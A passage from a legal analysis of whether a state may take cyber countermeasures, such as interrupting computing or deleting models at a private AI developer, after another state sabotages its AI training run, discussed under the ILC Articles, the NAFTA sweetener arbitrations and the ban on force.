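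Britain's wording could cover two claims. One is that separate breaches form a single breach that continues through the gaps between them. The other is that operations too minor to break any rule individually can add up to a breach. Article 15 recognises a breach made up of a series of acts only where the series is "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The standard examples are genocide and apartheid, where the rule itself concerns systematic conduct. The duty to respect sovereignty does not obviously work this way. A does not need the second claim if corrupting the training run was itself a breach, but it might if B had only probed A's networks hundreds of times.

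The first claim would help A considerably, because if the campaign is continuing, A can seek cessation as well as money and more easily argue that its response is urgent. But rival intelligence services probe each other all the time. If every probe belonged to one endless breach, each government could claim a permanent right to interfere with the other's computers. A should therefore have to identify the operations that make up the campaign and accept at some point that it is over. None of the governments that support the argument has said how long a pause must last before the campaign counts as over.

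### Deterring the next attack

Governments also want to prevent future attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. The priority ranked highest for importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

Countermeasures can lawfully serve only part of that goal. Under Article 30, a responsible state must offer assurances and guarantees that it will not repeat its breach, if the circumstances require them. B might promise publicly to leave A's programme alone, or agree to specific steps to restrain its intelligence service. According to Dias, whether A may use countermeasures to obtain such a guarantee depends on whether the countermeasures are proportionate. Dias bases this on the Commission's discussion of satisfaction, which did not mention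 guarantees, but the same reasoning fits guarantees too. A has a better case for demanding a guarantee if B has attacked several times than if B attacked once and then paid compensation.

Poland goes a little further, describing countermeasures as a way to persuade a state to fulfil its obligations and also to persuade it "against further violations". If this means further violations by the same state, it is close to seeking a guarantee of non-repetition. It does not justify making an example of B to frighten a third country, because B can promise not to attack again but can do nothing to satisfy that purpose.

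To deter others, A can rely on better security, prosecutions and retorsion, none of which has to stop when B has paid.

### Demand, notice and urgency

The demand has a firmer basis in customary law than the other procedural steps in Article 52. The Commission found that the demand appeared to reflect general practice and that international tribunals had insisted on it. Crawford, the last special rapporteur, thought it followed from the purpose of countermeasures. A government may not know that it is in breach. B's ministers, for example, may not know what their intelligence service did. If a government would have complied when asked, the countermeasure was unnecessary.

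A demand is also easy to make. Dias suggests that a general condemnation, or an earlier UN resolution condemning the same conduct, may be enough. It would be better for A to be specific. Under Article 43, A may say what B should do to end the breach and what form reparation should take, which also tells B how to avoid countermeasures. The Commission says that an injured state may send the demand and the notice together and act soon afterwards. A could therefore send one message that accuses B of corrupting the training run, asks for $400 million, announces countermeasures and offers talks, as long as B has some chance to reply before A acts.

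An injured state may take urgent countermeasures to protect its rights, which the Commission explains include the right to take countermeasures. This supports the adapted reading's argument about warnings that would defeat a response. But the Commission's examples, temporary freezes and stay orders, keep things as they are until the dispute is settled. A short interruption of F's computing somewhat resembles a freeze, but deleting F's models does not.

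The exception for urgent cases does not remove the duty to make the demand first. In his 1992 survey, Arangio-Ruiz found that states had done so in the great majority of incidents, including urgent ones. He also found cases in which states had urgently frozen assets without a prior demand. He thought this might be because the governments were already arguing openly about the breach, which made a formal demand unnecessary.

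Some governments now want an exception to the demand requirement too. Dias counted at least five in 2024: the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. Others have clearly relaxed only the duty of notice. The table sorts the governments' published positions by the step they would let a state skip and their main reason.

| What a state may skip | Because it has to act urgently | Because complying would expose or defeat the response |
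|---|---|---|
| The demand | United States, Switzerland, Italy | United Kingdom, Costa Rica |
| Notice, with no clear exception for the demand | France, Netherlands, Sweden, Czech Republic, Austria | Norway, Israel |

Some states' positions are too vague to classify. Denmark says that it may not always be feasible to follow the procedural rules in cyberspace, and Finland says that some of them may need adjusting. Dias reads both statements as referring to the duty of notice. Canada wants state practice to settle how far that duty extends.

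The reason for an exception to the notice requirement matters once the attack is over. On the American, Swiss or Italian view, A would have to show that it needed to act immediately, which is difficult months after B corrupted the training run, but on the British or Costa Rican view it could argue that any warning would ruin its plan. Britain adds that a decision to act without notice must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of inducing compliance.

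Costa Rica would waive the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate whenever they would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure, so even some countries without powerful cyber forces want flexible rules. When its own exception does not apply, Switzerland is stricter than the Commission because it expects the injured state to announce which measures it plans to take.

Dias concludes that the duty to make a demand still applies in cyberspace, because there is too little state practice to have changed it. A has little reason to skip the demand, since it can make one without revealing what it plans to do.

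### What a secret reply can achieve

Secret sabotage that looks like a malfunction puts no pressure on B. Even if B suspects A, it may not know whether paying compensation would prevent another interruption. B can learn what A wants from a prior demand, but it still has to connect the failure at F with that demand.

Most official arguments for secrecy concern the method or timing of the response. Norway, for example, would allow a state to act without notice if a warning would reveal its methods or prevent the countermeasure from working. These arguments give A good reason not to tell B how or when it will enter F's systems, but no good reason to hide its responsibility permanently. A could still follow Deeks's model and explain itself to B afterwards.

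If A tells B about the operation, A may lose the use of the flaw it exploited and face retaliation, though telling B privately would at least avoid a public quarrel. But if A stayed silent, and B later exposed the operation and took A to court, A would struggle to explain how a measure it had concealed from B was supposed to persuade B to pay.

### When A has to stop

A must end its countermeasures once B has complied, and suspend them earlier if the breach is over and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states. At the International Court of Justice, a case is pending from the moment one state notifies the Court of its application, even if the other disputes the Court's jurisdiction. A tribunal created for one dispute counts only once it has been set up, which can take time even when both sides cooperate. A complaint to the UN Security Council does not count, nor does an arbitration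 between B and a private company.

The Commission reasons that a court can protect A in the meantime through provisional measures, which are temporary orders made before judgment. A might ask the court to order B to preserve its records of the operation or to refrain from using the copied weights. If B ignored the order, refused to take part in the proceedings or rejected the final judgment, A could resume its countermeasures.

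B can therefore halt A's countermeasures by stopping its attack and taking the dispute to court. But an international court can generally hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and A and B may never have done so. Going to court is also not enough while B's attack continues. If A can show that B's operations form a continuing campaign, it does not have to suspend its countermeasures just because one operation has ended. Dias adds that even then, the duty to settle disputes peacefully may weigh against acting while a case is pending, depending on the politics of the dispute and on whether B could exploit delays.

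Under these rules, A must design its operation so that A can restore F's computing promptly when B complies. If A's software cannot be switched off, or spreads to systems that A cannot reach, A will be unable to stop when the law requires it to.

### Interrupted computing and deleted models

Article 49(3) requires countermeasures to be reversible as far as possible, but it refers to resuming the suspended duties, not to undoing every effect. A could therefore defend deleting F's models on the ground that it could go back to respecting B's sovereignty the next morning. But almost any single act of destruction would then count as reversible, which the Commission did not intend. It wrote that countermeasures should not create situations that nobody can put right whatever the responsible state does, and that inflicting irreparable damage on that state could amount to punishment.

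In the 1997 case about the diversion of the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance and must "therefore be reversible". The Court had already found the diversion disproportionate, so it expressly declined to rule on whether it was reversible. Deeks nonetheless cites the diversion as probably unlawful partly because it was irreversible. The Commission treats reversibility as a less strict requirement, and accepts that some side effects may be permanent.

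Denmark has said that it is unclear what reversibility means for cyber operations. The problem arises with AI systems because the same operation can have very different effects depending on what F has saved.

Interrupting F's computing is the easiest reply to defend. F loses a day's work and some revenue, and A cannot return either, but the same is true when a state suspends an airline's landing rights. A has to be careful if F is in the middle of a training run. Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model, so that they can resume after a failure. If F saved one an hour before the interruption, it loses that hour's progress as well as the time its computers are off. If its last usable checkpoint is three weeks old, a one-day interruption could set it back more than three weeks.

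If A deletes models that F can restore from backups, the effect may also be temporary. But A has to know that the backups exist, that they work and that its own operation will not damage them. A cannot safely assume this from outside, and if it is wrong, it will have destroyed the models permanently.

Deleting the only copy is very hard to reconcile with Article 49. F might train a similar model, but that would take money and months of computing, and F might not get the same result. More importantly, A would lose its means of pressure. A countermeasure works because B can end it by complying, but paying A would not restore a deleted model.

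In the debate over Russia's frozen assets, some lawyers argue that states may freeze the assets as a countermeasure but may not confiscate them, because confiscation is too final. Dias replies that governments can sometimes reverse a confiscation, and that it may be more effective because the money can go towards repairing the damage in Ukraine. Neither of Dias's arguments supports deletion by A. A cannot undo a deletion unless a copy survives, and deletion produces nothing that A could use to replace its training run.

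A could instead encrypt F's models and keep the key, which would give B a reason to negotiate and let A restore the models once B had complied. This would look like a ransomware attack, and A would have to be sure that the key worked and that B knew the terms. Deeks suggests that even encryption that forced Russia to replace government servers might be proportionate after interference in an American election, although it would not be reversible. If so, irreversible measures are not automatically unlawful, but it does not follow that a state may choose one when a reversible measure would work. Encrypting F's models so that they could be recovered would probably also put more pressure on B than deleting them.

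A cannot recover the three months it lost. That loss is relevant to how severe its response may be, but it does not remove A's duty to choose a reversible measure if an effective one is available. If A objects that F should not be able to recover its time either, it is arguing for retaliation.

### Stopping the attack directly

If B's attack is still under way, A may prefer to disable the computers carrying it out rather than pressure B to stop. Lawyers disagree about whether this can be a countermeasure. Under Article 49, countermeasures must "induce" the other state to comply, but a state that shuts down the attacker's server ends the breach itself instead of inducing the other state to end it.

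Dias thinks direct action can qualify. "Induce" can reasonably mean obtaining or securing compliance, and several governments used similar language while the Commission was drafting the Articles. Countermeasures are coercive in any case, and pressure often cannot be separated from prevention. A government that freezes a bank account may want both to pressure its owner and to stop the money from funding the breach. The Commission's reports treated direct and indirect measures as equivalent.

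Several governments agree in substance. The Netherlands gives the example of shutting down networks or systems that another state is using for a cyberattack. Norway says an injured state could disrupt an aggressor's ability to carry out an operation such as election interference. Switzerland would sometimes allow a state to block the computer system behind an incident, or to compromise other systems abroad, provided the aim is to make the responsible state stop.

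These views are sensible, because it would be strange if A could interrupt an unrelated service in B to make B call off an attack, but could not stop the attack directly. Direct action is also easier to reconcile with secrecy, since disabling a server stops the attack from that server whether or not B knows who did it. But A would still have to make a demand and meet the other conditions, and it would owe its usual duties to any third country through which B had routed the attack.

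Disabling a server may achieve little if B can move to another within hours, and it does not repair damage already done. But direct action can sometimes provide reparation too. Dias mentions withholding a payment due to the responsible state. If A owes B money under an agreement, A could withhold up to $400 million until B compensates it for the training run. A could release the payment later, B would know what it had to do, and A would not need to break into F's computers. If A has this option and still sabotages F, it will find it harder to show that it wanted reparation rather than revenge.

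A can justify interfering with F as direct action against the breach only if F's computers are part of it. If B's service is running the attack from F's data centre, A could try to disable the machines involved, but only for as long as necessary to stop the attack. If F has nothing to do with the attack, interrupting its computing cannot stop the attack directly, and A would be using F's losses to put pressure on B's government.

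## Whether a private AI firm may be the target

A countermeasure must be aimed at the state that broke the law. In *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission explains that the word "only" in Article 49 limits the target as well as the purpose. This seems to exclude F, which is a company, but every measure against B falls on some official, company or machine, and lawyers disagree about which of these A may act against.

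Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions: what A physically interferes with, and to whom A owes the duty it breaks. If A interrupts F's computing, it interferes with F's machines and, in most governments' view, also breaks the duty it owes B to respect B's sovereignty. Someone who looks at the interference will say that A has targeted F, while someone who looks at the duty will say that A has targeted B.

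### What the wording supports

The Commission's text gives more support to the second question. Under Article 49(2), a countermeasure suspends duties that the injured state owes to the responsible state. The Commission's example of who may not be targeted is a third state whose rights the measure would breach. It accepts that a measure may incidentally harm others. If a state suspends transit rights, companies in other countries may lose the use of a route, but if they have "no individual rights in the matter they cannot complain". The Commission reasons similarly about companies that lose business when a state suspends a trade agreement. On this approach, F's losses alone don't make the measure unlawful, and F has a complaint against A only if international law gives F a right of its own.

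Other phrases cast doubt on whether a state may target a private firm at all. The Commission calls such losses "indirect or collateral effects" and accepts that countermeasures may "incidentally" affect third parties. It also writes that states must direct countermeasures at the responsible state and not at third parties, and it does not limit "third parties" to other states. Shutting down F's computers would be hard to describe as a side effect of a measure against B.

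The Tallinn Manual allows the same argument. Rule 20 lets a state respond to another state's breach. Rule 25 forbids a countermeasure that violates a legal duty owed to a third state "or other party", and a company could be such a party. But Rule 25, too, helps F only if A owes F a legal duty.

Schmitt, who directed the Manual, drew the distinction explicitly in 2014. He wrote that the target need not be a government body or a government computer, as long as the state is the "object" of the measure. Suppose officials in one state alter data to destroy confidence in another country's private banks. Schmitt would let the victim state do the same to private banks in the responsible state, because the purpose is to make that state stop. The example does not suggest that those banks did anything wrong. It directly supports A's case, but it is short, and Schmitt does not discuss what happens if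 a bank never recovers.

### A firm that acted for B

In the second version of the case, F helped attack A's programme on B's instructions. Dias would let A direct its countermeasures at F's activities or property, because the rules on attribution treat these as B's own.

This argument is convincing for F's activities but goes too far for its property. The rules on attribution concern conduct. If F's security team wrote the code that corrupted the training run, B is responsible for that work, but the computers on which F trains a translation model do not become B's. A therefore has its strongest case for sabotaging the systems that the security team used. To justify interrupting the rest of F's business, A needs much the same argument as it would for targeting a firm that had no part in the attack.

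F's guilt doesn't give A a right to punish it either. F's role helps A's case mainly as evidence that B relies on F and would notice an interruption.

If F attacked A's programme on its own initiative, B may not have breached international law. Schmitt describes a private firm that hacks a competitor in another country. The competitor's government may take countermeasures against the firm only if the firm's conduct is attributable to its state, or if that state wrongly failed to control it. In the second case, the government may respond only in proportion to the state's failure, not to everything the firm did.

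Countermeasures enforce duties between states, which explains an odd result of Schmitt's two examples. An innocent bank is a possible target because its government did wrong, while a guilty firm may be protected from countermeasures because its government did not. A has to deal with a guilty firm through prosecutors, courts and requests for B's help.

### Does F's closeness to the government matter?

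A may argue that F is private only in name because B subsidises it, owns some of its shares or buys its models for the army. As with the Chinese companies accused of distillation, none of these ties makes F part of the state. They matter only as evidence of whether a particular act by F can be attributed to B.

| F's tie to B | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| B subsidises F or owns shares in it | None by itself |
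| B's army uses F's models | F's work for other customers remains private. The army's own use of the models is state conduct. |
| B's law obliges companies to help its intelligence service when asked | Shows that B could have given an order, not that it gave one |
| B instructed F to carry out the attack, or directed or controlled F's part in it | F's part counts as B's conduct |
| B's law gives F a governmental task | What F does in performing that task counts as B's conduct |

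A law that obliges companies to help the state should not be enough to make F an arm of B, though A will probably be most tempted to rely on one because it can say that F would have had to obey. Such a law usually covers every company in the country. If the possibility of an order were enough, every software firm and telephone operator in B would count as an arm of the state, and A could attribute to B anything that any of them did.

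Under the rule A proposes, if a defence contract made F a government target, A's own AI developers with such contracts would be government targets too.

F's ties to B's government may still affect which part of F's business A should choose. Suppose B's defence ministry runs its payroll on computers it rents from F. A could interrupt the ministry's account and leave F's commercial customers alone. F owns the machines, but A would be disrupting the state's activity, so A could much more easily describe B as the target. The pressure would also reach B's government directly. A would have to avoid systems whose failure could endanger people, and B might take interference with its defence ministry as preparation for something worse.

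A subsidy or a shareholding can also help A show that pressure on F could induce B to comply. If B's treasury has put billions into F, ministers will probably care when F stops working. But that funding doesn't make F's models B's property.

### A firm whose computers B used

B's intelligence service might run its attack from F's computers. It could break into them, rent them under a false name, or rent them openly without F asking what they were for.

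Dias thinks that if B uses private devices for a wrongful operation, A may affect those devices to make B stop or repair the breach, and treats the harm to them as an incidental effect of the response. This holds even if F doesn't know that B is using its machines. If B's agents took over forty of F's machines, F is a victim too, but A cannot stop the attack on itself without affecting those machines.

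F's knowledge has a limited effect. If F knew what its customer was doing and kept taking the money, it has less reason to complain when A disables the machines, and it might face prosecution in A for helping with a crime. But selling a service to a government is different from acting on its instructions, so F's knowledge does not make B responsible for F's other business.

The harder issue is how much of F's system A may disturb. A large data centre may hold tens of thousands of machines and serve thousands of customers. If A can identify the forty machines that B is using, it has no good reason to disconnect the whole data centre. If it can't, the damage to everyone else counts when A judges whether its response is proportionate.

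A should also consider telling F about the attack. A cloud provider can close a customer's account without damaging anything, and a firm that has been hacked has good reason to remove the intruder. If F would act promptly, A will struggle to explain why it had to break in. A has a better argument for acting alone if F might warn B, or if B might forbid F to cooperate.

B's agents might use an ordinary subscription to F's AI model to write their malicious code. F would then be in much the same position as the company that made the agents' laptops. If B needs the model from minute to minute to keep the attack going, A could argue that interrupting the agents' access stops the breach directly. But if B used the model only to prepare the code, interrupting F's service would not stop the breach.

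Dias's wording goes a little further than these examples. It would allow effects on the devices B used "or other privately-owned infrastructure". That phrase more naturally covers equipment connected to the attack or to A's response than an uninvolved data centre, although A could quote it to support interrupting one. Dias was discussing incidental harm, and insists in the same passage that a state may not direct countermeasures at third parties, including private ones.

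Once B has stopped using F's machines, A can no longer claim to be stopping an attack from them. If A then targets F to obtain reparation, F is in almost the same position as a firm that had no part in the attack.

### The argument for acting against an uninvolved firm

In the main version of the case, F neither helped with the attack nor provided the computers for it. A's lawyers would still say that A's act is directed against B, because corrupting or interrupting systems on B's territory breaches a duty that A owes to B. They would argue that Article 22 excuses this breach because B broke its own duty first. They would add that F may lose money, but so do many companies when other states respond to their governments' breaches.

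The Air Services case gives this argument some support. France was the responsible state, and it, not Air France, had decided which aircraft Pan Am could use. The United States still put pressure on France by threatening to block Air France's flights. The threat to the airline's business was deliberate, so "incidental" in the Commission's commentary cannot simply mean unintended. If a state could never use a company's losses as pressure, many ordinary trade countermeasures would be unlawful.

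A narrower rule would also treat countries unequally. If A could interfere only with B's state property, a country with a government AI laboratory would be much more exposed to countermeasures than one that left the same work to private firms. B could then reduce its exposure by selling its laboratory, which would be strange, since its duty to repair the damage would be the same after the sale.

A's argument also does not allow it to do whatever it likes to F. The Commission writes that committing a breach does not expose a state to every countermeasure, however severe. On this view, the other conditions for countermeasures protect F, even though its private status does not.

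### The argument against

F's lawyers would answer that the Air France case differs in an important way. Air France could land at US airports only because France had secured permission in a treaty, so by threatening to withhold that permission, the United States was threatening to take back a benefit it had promised to France. F doesn't need A's permission to run computers in B. A would be entering F's systems and taking away something A never provided.

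The same is true of the Commission's other examples. A company that goes bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement has lost access to a market, but it keeps its factory and can try to sell elsewhere. The Commission's example of freezing assets concerns the assets "of a State", not those of private citizens who live there. Dias similarly suggests that an injured state could freeze the assets of the responsible state or of the perpetrators. Neither freeze would cover the property of an uninvolved company.

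Sabotaging F also raises a problem of fairness. F did not order the attack, could not have prevented it and cannot pay reparation on B's behalf. It can only ask its government to comply, which may be hopeless if B is a dictatorship. A would be harming F because of its nationality, and the harm would last longer the more firmly B refused to pay.

A can answer part of this. F benefits from A's duty to B not to interfere on B's territory, much as Air France benefited from a duty owed to France under the air services agreement. Freezing trade can also harm an innocent company more than a day without computing does. If the law allows a trade freeze, F's innocence alone cannot explain why it would forbid shutting down F's computing for a day.

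But the objection becomes stronger as A moves from interrupting F's operations to destroying its assets. During a short interruption, A suspends its respect for B's sovereignty and F loses some business, which is fairly close to the accepted examples. If A deletes F's only copy of a model, F cannot get it back even if B complies. The loss to F is then the main result of the measure, and A cannot credibly call it incidental to a dispute between governments.

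A can therefore reasonably argue from the wording of Article 49 that a brief and reversible interruption is lawful, but the wording doesn't settle the question. The best-known decisions on countermeasures concern landing rights, taxes and a diverted river, not sabotage of an uninvolved company. A would be asking a court to extend the rule, and the court might well ask why A had not chosen a government target or withheld money it owed to B.

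### The Mexican sweetener cases

Three arbitrations tested a related argument. Mexico said that the United States had broken a trade agreement, and it responded with a tax that fell on foreign-owned companies. The companies then sued Mexico.

Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, Mexico expected to sell its surplus sugar to the United States duty-free. The two governments had exchanged letters in 1993 on calculating the surplus, but the English and Spanish versions differed. For 2000–2001 the United States set a duty-free quota of 116,000 tons, while Mexico put its surplus at about 500,000, according to the award in the case brought by Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), available from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Mexico requested an arbitration panel in August 2000, but the two countries had still not set one up when the Mexican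 Congress acted at the end of 2001.

From January 2002 to the end of 2006, Mexico charged a 20% tax on soft drinks that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax hit producers of high-fructose corn syrup, which had been replacing sugar in Mexican soft drinks.

ADM (jointly with its partner Tate & Lyle), Corn Products International and Cargill each brought a claim against Mexico under NAFTA's Chapter 11, which let investors from one member country sue another member's government. Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States. All three tribunals rejected the defence, but for different reasons.

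| Case | Does the investor hold rights of its own? | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| ADM (2007) | No, according to the majority | Mexico had not imposed the tax to make the United States comply, and the tax was disproportionate |
| Corn Products (2008) | Yes | A countermeasure against the United States could not take away the company's own rights |
| Cargill (2009) | Yes | Same as Corn Products |

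The ADM tribunal accepted that a countermeasure could in principle defeat an investor's claim, because NAFTA's Chapter 11 neither provided for nor excluded countermeasures. Two of the three arbitrators thought that NAFTA's standards for treating investors were duties between the member states, and that the companies had only a procedural right to bring a claim. The third, Arthur Rovine, disagreed.

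Mexico still lost because of the tax's purpose. A congressional committee had described the tax as a way to avoid major injury to the sugar industry, and one legislator told Congress that it was committed to protecting that industry. The tribunal awarded the companies $33.5 million of the $100 million they had claimed, according to *ADM v. Mexico*, a case record kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

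The tribunal in Corn Products began from the Commission's view that a countermeasure may affect a third party's interests but not extinguish its rights. Mexico argued that the company was merely enforcing rights belonging to the United States. The tribunal found this "counterintuitive", according to the decision published by ICSID. The company sued in its own name, controlled the case, kept any compensation and could take a legal position that its own government opposed. Mexico therefore owed Corn Products duties separate from those it owed the United States. The tribunal saw no room for a defence based on wrongdoing "not of the claimant but of its State of nationality".

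The tribunal would have rejected the defence anyway, because Mexico could not prove the earlier American breach. The United States was not a party, and the tribunal had no power to decide whether it had broken the sugar rules. Mexico argued that it was enough to have genuinely believed it had a reasonable prospect of proving the breach, but the tribunal required an actual breach. It also refused to suspend the case until the governments had settled the sugar dispute, which they still hadn't done more than a year after the hearings.

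Cargill, which also challenged an import permit requirement, won about $77 million. Mexico lost roughly $170 million across the three cases.

### How much of this applies to sabotage?

IISD, a research institute that follows investment disputes, concluded from Corn Products that states would find it particularly hard to use countermeasures as a defence against foreign investors. The result in that case helps F more than the reasoning does.

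The company in Corn Products won because a treaty gave it rights. The tribunal said that companies can hold rights under international law, and that whether a treaty confers them depends on the intention behind it. The duty to respect sovereignty comes from custom, and A owes it to B. If A breaches only that duty, F has an interest but no right under the distinction drawn in Corn Products.

An investment treaty between A and B probably wouldn't change that. Such treaties generally protect investments that companies from one country make in the other. Corn Products had a business in Mexico, while F's data centre is in its home country, B. If F also had an office or a data centre in A, and A seized it in response to B's attack, the sweetener cases would apply almost directly. F could therefore have a better claim against A over a special tax on its branch there than over the destruction of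 its main computers in B, for which it would have to rely on B to claim compensation from A.

F could try to build on another part of the decision. When a state brings a claim over harm to one of its citizens or companies, lawyers have traditionally said it asserts its own right. The Corn Products tribunal called this a fiction and pointed to two rules that make no sense if the state is the only victim. The injured person must usually try the local courts first, and must keep the same nationality throughout the dispute. F could say it is equally artificial to treat B as the only victim when A sabotages F.

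But the tribunal limited the point by distinguishing Air Services. That case was between two governments and concerned a direct injury to a state, so the airline did not have to go to local courts first. A dispute between A and B over an intrusion into B's territory would look more like Air Services. F would do better to rely on a rule that protects companies or their owners directly, such as a human right to property where one applies. Article 33 of the Commission's Articles preserves any right that a person or company holds directly against the state.

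If F has such a right, A's excuse for breaching its duty to B does not remove it. The Corn Products tribunal explained that the same act can be excused under one duty and remain unlawful under another. A might owe B nothing for violating B's sovereignty and still have to compensate F.

A's own statements could also count against it. In ADM, the legislators' words showed that they wanted to protect a domestic industry. A has its own AI programme, so it has an obvious commercial or strategic reason to slow F down. If A's ministers tell parliament that sabotaging F will help A catch up, a tribunal could easily conclude that reparation was not the real aim.

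In Corn Products, Mexico also weakened its own case by arguing that the tax was aimed at the United States. It thereby conceded that it had targeted the producers partly because of their American links, which the tribunal treated as proof of discrimination by nationality. A could face the same problem if it took measures against F's branch in A and a treaty required it to treat investors from B equally.

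The problem of proof would arise wherever F could sue A without B taking part. A would have to show that B committed the original attack, and the tribunal might have no power to decide that. A could then lose even if it had correctly identified the attacker. A would have a stronger case before a court that could hear both governments.

Article 22 excuses A's act in its international dispute with B, but it does not change B's domestic law, so a prosecutor in B could still charge A's agents with breaking into F's computers.

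### Servers, customers and owners in other countries

F may keep some of its computers outside B. If A interrupts F's machines in a third state, C, it interferes on C's territory. B's breach does not excuse this, because C has done nothing to A. F's nationality does not change this, because C's sovereignty also covers foreign-owned machines on its territory.

This is a serious practical limit on A. Cloud companies can move work between countries automatically, and a developer may store copies of a model in several countries. An operation that starts in B may spread to a backup of the model in C. A would need to know where F's systems are before it acts, and to confine its software to the machines in B.

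To reach those machines, A's commands may also pass through cables and routers in C. Schmitt thinks this does not make a countermeasure against B unlawful unless a specific obligation forbids it. Launching the operation from C's territory may breach a duty to C, but that alone would not deprive A of its excuse towards B. Breaking into a computer in C and routing the operation through it is riskier. On the African Union's view that any unauthorised access violates sovereignty, A would then have wronged C even if the computer kept working.

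Customers in C need a different analysis, because A may harm them without touching any computer there. An online shop that loses F's chatbot for a day will probably lose sales. It has a contract with F, but no right against A to have F's service available. Its loss is like that of the traders in the Commission's example.

If a hospital in C depends on F's models to read scans, an interruption could delay treatment and injure patients. C might then claim that A had caused serious harm on its territory, and B's breach would be no defence to that claim. Schmitt gives a similar warning about private banks. Blocking their traffic may disrupt other countries, and the responding state must consider whether it has breached a duty to any of them.

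Dias accepts that if an effect is unforeseeable, or too remote from what A did, A may not have caused it in the legal sense or breached any duty. That would be hard to argue about a well-known AI service. If F advertises its hospital customers abroad, A can foresee that they will be affected.

A measure can also be too broad from the start, as the sweetener dispute shows. According to the Commission's *Countermeasures*, when the United States challenged Mexico's tax at the World Trade Organization, the European Communities, as a third party, pointed out that the tax applied to products from any country, not only the United States, which made it difficult to defend as a countermeasure. A would face the same objection if it disabled a data centre that F shared with companies from five other countries.

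Suppose pension funds in C hold most of F's shares and lose money when A interrupts F's computing. International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company over measures taken by Spain. A claim by C would probably fail for similar reasons, unless A had infringed a right belonging to the shareholders themselves. C could still respond with retorsion, and A might lose a friendly government's support over an operation meant to put pressure on B.

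The position changes if the company is incorporated in C and only runs a data centre in B. Interfering with the data centre still breaches a duty to B, which A may be able to excuse as a countermeasure. But C could argue that A also owed it a duty about how A treats its company, and A has no countermeasures defence against C. A would therefore need to check where the company is incorporated, as well as where its computers are, before choosing a target.

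## When sabotage becomes a use of force

Even where the law lets A act against F, Article 50 does not allow countermeasures to breach the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. If one of A's replies counts as force, A cannot justify it by showing that B attacked first or that the damage matched A's own losses. A would have to rely on self-defence, and few attacks on an AI programme would give it that right.

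The ban has a firm basis. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states must refrain from reprisals involving force, and the International Law Commission cites International Court of Justice judgments and several Security Council resolutions to the same effect. The ban does not cover political and economic pressure, but such pressure must still be proportionate and respect the other limits in Article 50.

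The ban also covers threats, so A has to word its notice to B carefully. A may announce countermeasures, but it may not threaten to burn down F's data centre unless B pays, even if it does not intend to carry out the threat.

### How lawyers recognise force

According to Schmitt and Pakkam, every government that has addressed the question decides whether a cyber operation is a use of force by looking at its effects, not the tool used. In September 2012, the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, set out the department's public position that a cyberattack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Poland's example is permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel's is hacking a railway network to make trains collide.

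For less obvious cases, lawyers ask about an operation's "scale and effects", meaning how much harm it does and what kind. The International Court of Justice used the phrase in the Nicaragua case to separate armed attacks from lesser incidents. The Tallinn Manual uses it to decide what counts as force at all, and NATO and many governments have followed. But the phrase does not specify how much harm is enough. According to a commentator in The National, some states objected to a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force, and negotiators removed it during UN talks that ended in July 2025.

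The Tallinn Manual compares cyber operations with conventional ones that count as force, and lists factors its experts expected governments to consider. The table applies the main factors to the deletion of F's only copy of a model.

| Factor | What it asks | If A deletes F's only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the harm? | Large financial loss, no physical damage |
| Immediacy | How soon do the effects appear? | At once |
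| Directness | How closely does the harm follow from the act? | Very closely |
| Invasiveness | How far does the operation intrude into protected systems? | Far, if F guards its models well |
| Measurability | Can anyone count the harm? | Partly: F knows what training cost, but not what its lead was worth |
| Military character | Is there a link to military operations? | Depends on who in A carries it out and why |
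| State involvement | How closely is a state involved? | Completely |
| Presumptive legality | Is this a kind of act that the law generally allows, such as propaganda? | Unlikely |

The experts also mentioned the political climate, the attacker's record and the nature of the target. Several factors in the table suggest that the deletion is a use of force, but they are not equally important. Only severity can decide the question alone, and here it suggests that the deletion is not force. A government that wanted to call it force could still build an argument from the other factors, which is a drawback of having so many.

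F's private ownership makes little difference to whether sabotage is a use of force. Iran has said that the ban on the use of force protects vital national infrastructure whether the public or the private sector owns it. If A blew up F's building, it would be using force on B's territory, and B could complain even though it does not own the building.

### Systems that stop working but do not break

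Governments disagree most about operations that disable something without damaging it. France says that an operation may be a use of force even if it causes no physical damage, depending on factors such as who launched it, how deeply it intruded and what it targeted. Norway says that digital sabotage against a country's banking system may also qualify if it causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation. The Netherlands and Denmark do not rule out that an operation with very serious economic effects could be a use of force.

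The commentator in The National takes the opposite view, that financial damage is not force, however great. Before cyber operations existed, lawyers had generally agreed that economic sanctions were not force. If this rule permits an embargo that ruins an economy, it seems odd to forbid malware that does less harm. But the comparison is imperfect, because an embargo withholds a state's own trade, while malware breaks into someone else's systems.

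Kudrin's *Cracking the Code* describes a middle position, under which an operation counts as an attack if the victim can recover only by replacing physical parts. This would matter if A's malware overwrote the built-in software of F's chips and left them intact but useless. Kudrin uses the debate to define an "armed attack" that triggers self-defence, but the governments cited were mostly discussing which operations count as "attacks" under the rules that protect civilians during a war. A government may want a broad definition for those rules and a narrow one for self-defence, so A can't assume that these views apply to both.

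Even the governments with the broadest views of force have in mind harm on the scale of a failing banking system or a national economy in trouble. The loss of one company's models would rarely cause harm on that scale, unless much of B's economy ran on them.

### Stuxnet

The best-known test case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that struck Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the program had to work without instructions from a human operator. It changed the speed of the fast-spinning centrifuges that enrich uranium while showing the plant's staff normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

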